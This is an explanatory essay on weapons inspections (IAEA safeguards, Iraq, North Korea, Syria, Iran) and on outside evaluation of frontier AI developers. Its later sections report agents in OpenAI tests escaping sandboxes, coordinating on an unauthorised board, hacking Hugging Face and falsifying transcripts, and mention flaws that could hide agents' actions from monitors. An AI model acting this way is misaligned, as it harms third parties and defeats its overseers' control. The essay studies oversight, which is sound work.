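A government that secretly builds nuclear, chemical or biological weapons can hide them better than any company could. It writes the records, guards the sites, decides who enters the country and can imprison an employee who talks. Inspectors can't force it to let them into a site and can only report the refusal to other governments, which may do nothing or go to war.

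### How nuclear safeguards work

Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries keep this promise through a system of inspection called safeguards. Safeguards concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, because a bomb needs one or the other and both are hard to make.

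A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the sites that handle it. It also gives the IAEA the design of each plant, so that inspectors know where material could enter and leave. The plant then keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors regularly work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The gap between the nuclear material a plant has on record and the amount inspectors measure is rarely exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors need to know whether the gap is large enough to conceal a bomb's worth of material. The IAEA sets that amount at 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs,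 so accounting alone cannot rule out a diversion.

Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. After measuring a container's contents, they close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace, and cameras record the storage area between visits. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, inspectors don't need to measure everything again. They take samples from containers to test whether the contents match the label. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect dust that shows what the plant has processed.

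The IAEA calls an unbroken record of where material has been "continuity of knowledge". A gap in this record can be permanent. Inspectors can reweigh the uranium in a store after a gap, but if the camera in a workshop that makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was off, they can't count how many centrifuges left during that time.

### Iraq's undeclared route to a bomb

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and found all the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium at undeclared sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors did not enter those buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never used this power against a government's wishes and had little information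 about where to look.

Iraq's programme became known after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

Safeguards were probably why Iraq left alone the fuel that inspectors were counting and tried to make its own uranium, which was slower and much more expensive. But after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it already faced a war and had little more to fear from an inspector's report, so it decided to seize the declared fuel and build a bomb quickly. American bombing interrupted this work in January 1991.

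### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that about 140 countries have brought into force. It requires a state to declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges or researching the production of nuclear fuel. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see any building there at two hours' notice. They can also visit certain other places at 24 hours' notice and take samples.

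Another reform, called modified Code 3.1, requires a state to submit the design of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, explains that the old rule allowed a state to wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. A state could therefore almost finish a plant before telling the IAEA.

These measures give inspectors more declarations to compare with one another and with satellite images or export records. A government that intends to cheat can refuse to join the Additional Protocol, although refusing may attract attention.

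### North Korea's plutonium samples

When North Korea let inspectors in during 1992, it said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had produced about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear site, and laboratories worked out how old the plutonium was.

The method relies on plutonium-241, an isotope that decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After t years, the share of the plutonium-241 that has turned into americium is

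1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

This comes to about 5% after one year, 9% after two and 14% after three. If North Korea had told the truth, all the samples should have been the same age. Instead, they indicated that it had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The inspectors proved that the declaration was false but could not tell whether North Korea was hiding a few grams or enough for a bomb.

The IAEA asked to examine two sites where American satellite images suggested that North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March 1993 announced it would leave the NPT. The next year it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about the fuel's history. After a crisis that could have led to war, it agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for oil and the promise of new reactors.

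Inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The agreement delayed the plutonium programme by about eight years, and the United States would hardly have accepted it without inspectors at Yongbyon. But North Korea was also secretly working on uranium enrichment, and monitoring that was not part of those inspectors' job.

### Iraq after 1991

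The inspectors who went to Iraq after the Gulf War had unusually strong support. They could go anywhere, and the Security Council had banned most Iraqi oil sales until the country disarmed. They supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and dismantled what remained of the nuclear programme.

The inspectors did their best detective work on biological weapons, which Iraq denied having made. They asked foreign suppliers about sales to Iraq and learned that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq's hospitals used well under a tonne a year. Iraq could not alter the suppliers' invoices as it could its own files, and in July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. The following month Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large collection of documents.

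American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. They also thought Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended. Inspections and sanctions had therefore achieved much more than the American and British governments believed when they went to war, though no one can say how much each contributed.

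Outsiders overestimated Iraq's arsenal partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and had kept few records. Weapons that inspectors could not account for therefore looked like a hidden arsenal. Iraq had also lied so often that few people believed its explanation.

Iraq had little reason to start telling the truth. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that neither further admissions nor continued denial was likely to get the sanctions lifted. The leadership also struggled to control its own subordinates. In the inspection game, a firm that complies is not penalised, but Iraq expected to be penalised whatever it did.

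### Biological and chemical weapons

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons but provides for no routine inspections, and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in apparently civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues mapped the victims' whereabouts and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on the same day.

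The outside world learned most about the programme from defectors, especially Vladimir Pasechnik, who fled to Britain in 1989. His account led to American and British visits to four laboratories in January 1991, but the hosts had time to prepare. The visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain as medical research, but no weapons.

Routine inspection might not have found much more. Laboratories can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a single vial, so inspectors can't track amounts of anthrax as they do plutonium. The same tanks can also produce either vaccines or weapons. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats.

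The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspection. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb it after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 they had left the country for destruction. But the inspectors found gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it many times without resolving them.

In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Inspectors had kept samples of Syria's declared stockpile, and chemists found that the sarin had probably been made with an ingredient from that stockpile. The declaration had therefore helped to expose what Syria had left out. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors estimated that more than 100 undeclared sites might be connected with the programme.

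Syria's disarmament was still worthwhile because it removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that the government could otherwise have used. But it did not deter the government from keeping some of its stock or using chemical weapons again. Russia vetoed several Security Council attempts to investigate or punish the attacks, so Syria could expect to escape much of the penalty even when inspectors exposed its violations.

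### What the IAEA can no longer verify in Iran

In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear warhead in late 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed such exposures. If the agencies were right, the risk of further exposure deterred the most incriminating part of the programme. But the United States had invaded Iraq earlier in 2003, and that may have frightened Iran's leaders more than inspections did.

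A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors extra access, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it.

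Inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* notes that all of Iran's enrichment activities were still under safeguards shortly before the attacks of June 2025. By then Iran had accumulated an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, and the IAEA had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, this uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. Inspection had not deterred Iran from producing the material, though Iran wasn't hiding it.

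On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. By November they had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran then cancelled an agreement on how inspections should resume, on the same day the board passed another resolution about Iran.

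The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, although 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities had come through the 2025 attacks unharmed. The IAEA listed what it could no longer verify:

- how much enriched uranium Iran has and where it is;
- whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium or separating plutonium;
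- how many centrifuges it has;
- whether it has nuclear material that it never declared.

In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful uses (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). This describes what inspectors know and is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

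Even if Iran readmits inspectors, they may be unable to tell whether it is hiding enough uranium for a bomb. If they find 399 kg of its roughly 441 kg of the most highly enriched uranium, the missing 42 kg would be enough for one. The bombing might have destroyed or buried it, or Iran might have moved it. The IAEA has used satellite images to observe vehicles regularly coming and going near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of the uranium, but it can't see what they are carrying.

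In September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* described action there as unlikely because Iran's allies Russia and China have vetoes.

### When inspection makes a state less safe

Even a state with nothing to hide may lose a great deal by cooperating with inspectors, whereas innocent parties in most of the earlier cases lost little. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it, and a hostile government may obtain that information.

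*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because an agreement has to reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the other side could profit from attacking. The paper's model shows why it can be impossible to meet both conditions.

Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, k its cost and G the gain from success. Let τ be the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance is S, and it withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the discount for delay, an agreement can hold if

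[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left-hand side is a cheating state's expected loss, and the right-hand side is its expected gain. For example, if λ = 0.1, k = 1, G = 50 and S = 10, cheating is worth 4 and the agreement holds if τ is at least one third. It would hold with inspectors who detect 60% of attempts, but not with spies and satellites that detect only 20%.

Now suppose the inspections also reveal where to strike, which makes attacking worth 7 more to the monitoring state. It will attack unless it keeps at least 7 of the original 10, which leaves only 3 to reward compliance. Even if inspectors were certain to catch every attempt, a state that cheated would expect to lose that 3 and gain 4, so no amount of inspection can make this agreement hold.

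Coe and Vaynman apply the argument to three periods that they say account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed the weakness of its forces. Countries did limit their battleships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, but they accepted inspectors in the rare cases where they judged the risk small.

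In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it feared the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam. It had good grounds for this fear. US intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, and the targets of the American and British bombing in December 1998 included units that protected him.

Iran makes a similar case today. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. The US State Department has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says this could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran, Russia and China say full inspections can resume only when attacks and threats end and Iran has credible guarantees, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm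 as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that nothing technical prevents the inspectors from returning. That doesn't answer Iran's objection, because an inspector who found the missing uranium would show Iran's enemies whether their bombs had destroyed it and, if not, where to aim next. However, the attackers already knew where the main enrichment plants were, and the IAEA's findings did not necessarily cause the military action that followed them.

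Other writers think the main difficulty is that violations go unpunished. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, says Washington rarely acts on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If so, better inspections would achieve little, since a state that expects no punishment has no reason to fear being caught. Syria's experience supports this view, but Iraq's and Iran's do not, because both countries suffered sanctions and attack.

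Domestic politics may matter too. Vaynman's later book argues that political upheaval at home can make rivals more willing to reach agreements, sometimes with intrusive verification (summarised in New Books Network, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, 2026). Coe and Vaynman had treated domestic opposition mainly as a result of the trade-off, because hawks reject agreements that they think nobody can check. Both explanations could be true, which makes it harder to say how many agreements failed because of the trade-off alone.

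Negotiators can also reduce the trade-off. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, and American and Russian inspectors have counted warheads under covers that hid their design. (Proposals to verify international agreements on AI face a similar problem, which a later section discusses.) Covers are less useful in Iran, where the sensitive information is the location of the uranium, which inspectors need to know.

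### Deterrence, detection, delay and displacement

The table separates four effects that people often combine when they say that inspections "worked" or "failed".

| Programme | Deterred? | Detected? | Delayed? | Displaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Only theft of declared fuel, until 1990 | No | Probably, by forcing a slower method | Yes, to undeclared buildings |
| North Korea after 1992 | No | Yes, but not the amount of plutonium | Yes, together with the 1994 agreement | Probably, to uranium enrichment |
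| Iraq after 1991 | Largely, together with sanctions | Yes, though biological weapons took four years | Yes | Some early concealment, but no lasting programme |
| Soviet biological weapons | No; no routine inspection | No; defectors exposed it | No sign of it | Not by inspection |
| Syrian chemical weapons | No, since it kept and used some | Partly | Most of the stock was removed | Some stock remained hidden |
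| Iran | Possibly warhead design after 2003 | Yes for declared enrichment, until June 2025 | Yes, under the 2015 agreement | Some past work was at undeclared sites; unknown since June 2025 |

The table includes only countries that tried to build banned weapons or came under serious suspicion, so it can't show how often inspection deters. Dozens of other countries have reactors and skilled physicists but have never started a weapons programme. Safeguards may be one reason, but many of these countries also have a nuclear-armed ally or face no threat that would justify the expense. Nobody has assigned safeguards at random, as California did with factory inspections, so their effect is hard to separate from these other reasons.

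### What a refusal reveals

A government that refuses an inspection may be innocent, so how much the refusal reveals depends on how often an innocent government would also refuse. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a government is hiding weapons, and that a guilty government would refuse a particular inspection 90% of the time. If an innocent government would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to 79%. If it would refuse 70% of the time because it fears attack, the chance rises only to 36%.

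North Korea's refusal of inspections in 1993 was strong evidence of a hidden weapons programme because laboratory tests had already contradicted its declaration and satellite images had pointed to particular buildings. Iraq's obstruction in the late 1990s was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because Saddam Hussein would have wanted to keep foreigners away from his bodyguards even if he had no weapons. Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites is also ambiguous, since a government protecting its uranium from another air raid would behave much like one secretly making a bomb.

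Inspectors can learn more by asking for something an innocent state could provide more safely. In 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the IAEA had planned to visit on the day Israel attacked. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. In February 2026 it offered to examine the plant's design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, without first going to the site. Iran did not take up the offer. It may have feared that even the drawings would help an attacker, but failing to show them is harder to excuse than keeping inspectors out of a bombed tunnel.

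## Who inspects AI developers now, and on whose terms?

The outsiders who examine AI companies have much less power than nuclear inspectors. Most have access because the company agreed to it, and the company largely decides what they see. These companies, called frontier AI developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most active outside evaluator is METR, a Californian non-profit that tests such models and reviews the companies' own risk assessments.

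### What an AI developer could conceal

A developer might fail to report an incident, such as one of its AI systems breaking into another company's computers. It might promise in its safety policy to test every new model before staff use it, then skip the tests to meet a deadline. It could run a test for dangerous abilities many times and publish only the reassuring results. It could also use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by testing cars that anyone could obtain, but outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for a pilot review.

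In all these examples, people at the company do something wrong. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, can also misbehave and try to hide it, and then the company may be the one deceived. The two problems overlap when a company keeps quiet about what its agents did, but they need different investigations. An outsider can learn a lot about an agent's behaviour without finding out whether a manager ignored a warning about it.

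### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, in computer environments that were supposed to be isolated. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day.

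OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

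The researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The other six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

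All seven questions were about the agents or the test. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but the researchers did not investigate either. They also had no mandate to check whether OpenAI had followed its own safety policy. The inquiry therefore provides a lot of information about the models' misbehaviour but very little about the company's conduct.

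Their main evidence was a set of transcripts, which are logs of each agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

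This was a good check, because if OpenAI had held back many transcripts, the board would have contained many messages with no sender. But OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board, and the researchers could not search its systems themselves, so they would have missed anything absent from both. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts.

Three people could not read all this in six days. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens (words or pieces of words), and an ordinary reader would need about 50 hours to read one million. So the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable and hard to check. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short post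 about the full report, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to that model. The researchers took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that the model biased its analysis in OpenAI's favour, but an outside auditor would ideally not need to rely on the audited company's own model to analyse the evidence.

### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The researchers also changed the draft's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In return, they could tell readers whether anything important was missing. The report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions noted in the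 text, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues also disclose in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. A factory auditor who wants next year's fee is under similar pressure, except that METR had no fee at stake and risked losing access instead.

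The researchers also found OpenAI's staff forthcoming, appreciated the company's willingness to share more data, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They had grounds for this praise, because OpenAI extended the planned two-day visit twice after the researchers identified gaps. A company trying to hide the incident would have been unlikely to do that.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the short time on site and the dependence on AI analysis, and quotes Greenblatt's own complaint that the analysis agents were often wrong or overconfident. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these criticisms rest on what the researchers themselves said. More days would have helped with the reading, but not with the questions that the agreement left out.

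### Evaluators who work inside the company

After the Hugging Face attack, developers began promising longer and deeper inspections. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company for an extended period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give outsiders similar access.

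Six days later Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators should have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe models during training, follow decisions about them, talk to staff, and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Such an inspection could expose a breach of company policy, which the Hugging Face inquiry could not do. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

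Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of the field, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, an evaluator should not:

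- belong to a frontier AI company or take direction from one;
- have other significant business with the company;
- accept any reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture seems not to meet the second condition. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude. An evaluator whose parent company earns money from a model has something to lose if the public stops trusting the model, even if the evaluator's fee is fixed.

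METR pays for its own part in Anthropic's programme. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and it says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Some people, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties are harder to rule out than funding, because few people in the field have the necessary skills and many of them have worked together.

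### The dispute over publication

Developers had long had final approval over what METR published. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the evaluation.

A test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer had stricter terms than the Hugging Face inquiry. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports several, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The evaluators saw internal code and documents, but they had an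 escort on site and used OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not decide on their own to reveal what OpenAI had removed from it.

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking considerable control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak. This is a real problem, because details of how a developer trains its model may be both valuable to a competitor and essential for judging the model's risks. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions and limits on access.

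Anthropic accepted much of this the next day. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff can share other information with them as they would with a colleague.

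Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are better than those of the Hugging Face inquiry, under which OpenAI could remove anything not already public. Other evaluators have less freedom at Anthropic. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

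Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But those examiners represent a regulator and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside researchers.

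OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but did not say what else had happened.

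The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denies.

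The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish the details of a disciplinary case, and the researchers may not know everything the company found. Both accounts could be partly true, if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against quieter employees.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk to inspectors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, and urged it to keep its promise to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, but employees will probably judge the risk by what happened to their colleagues. Fear of reprisals was a major obstacle for prison monitors too, and an AI company's staff are just as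 likely to hold back if they cannot tell which conversations might get them fired.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. It said the evaluators would get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The exact terms differ:

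- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice. It is sending six people for four months.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
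- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's tests for whether models behave as intended. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them, although it will also publish some findings.

The newsletter writer thezvi points out that Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to inspection, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. The table compares the other arrangements whose terms are clearest.

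| Arrangement | Access | Length | Staff interviews | Publication | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (Hugging Face inquiry) | Records that OpenAI supplied | Six days | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | OpenAI could remove non-public information | No fee; about $400,000 of free computing |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (monitoring test) | Internal code and documents, with an escort | Three weeks | Some technical staff | Broad summary; evaluators could not disclose redactions | METR takes no money from AI companies |
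| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, with three exclusions | Began in October 2026 | Staff may talk to METR as to a colleague, outside the exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise | METR's own |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four months | OpenAI selects the staff | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI supplies computing |
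| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and safety documents | Six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | No public results on models used only internally | OpenAI supplies computing |

Apollo can't publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo may report the refusal. This protects the company from rumours, but it weakens interview evidence where outsiders need it most, when there is no other record of what happened. If an engineer said that a manager had given an unrecorded order to ignore a failed test, Apollo would have no document to prove it, and OpenAI would have a strong incentive not to confirm it. Employees might also hesitate to talk at all, since OpenAI chose who would be interviewed and could probably guess the source.

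All three dismissed researchers objected that the agreements fell short of Altman's public promise of employee-like access. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, even though Altman had already made that promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed.

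The most serious criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. They cover models, training and tests. Evaluators may find faults that OpenAI missed, but they would be unlikely to expose a manager who concealed a breach of policy. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so later ones may go further. It has also linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the US government. The Accord asked for less than Altman had promised.

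### Who can demand the logs by law?

Companies can decline to renew any of these arrangements. A government could require companies to hand over their logs, but current laws give some regulators more power to do this than others.

The European Commission has the most direct powers to inspect AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a developer for any information it needs to check compliance, which could include logs. It can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. A developer that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

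The Commission can't use these powers to search a developer's offices, so it depends on the company to produce the right records. The Act mainly covers models that companies have put on the European market. It is doubtful how far the Act applies to a model that a developer uses only internally, and an internal model did most of the hacking in July.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but the law defines these narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent's break-in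 at another company therefore might not have to be reported.

SB 53 gives no outside auditor a right to examine logs. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. But if a company conceals an incident, the attorney general may never learn of the violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act does not provide for outside evaluators to inspect the company.

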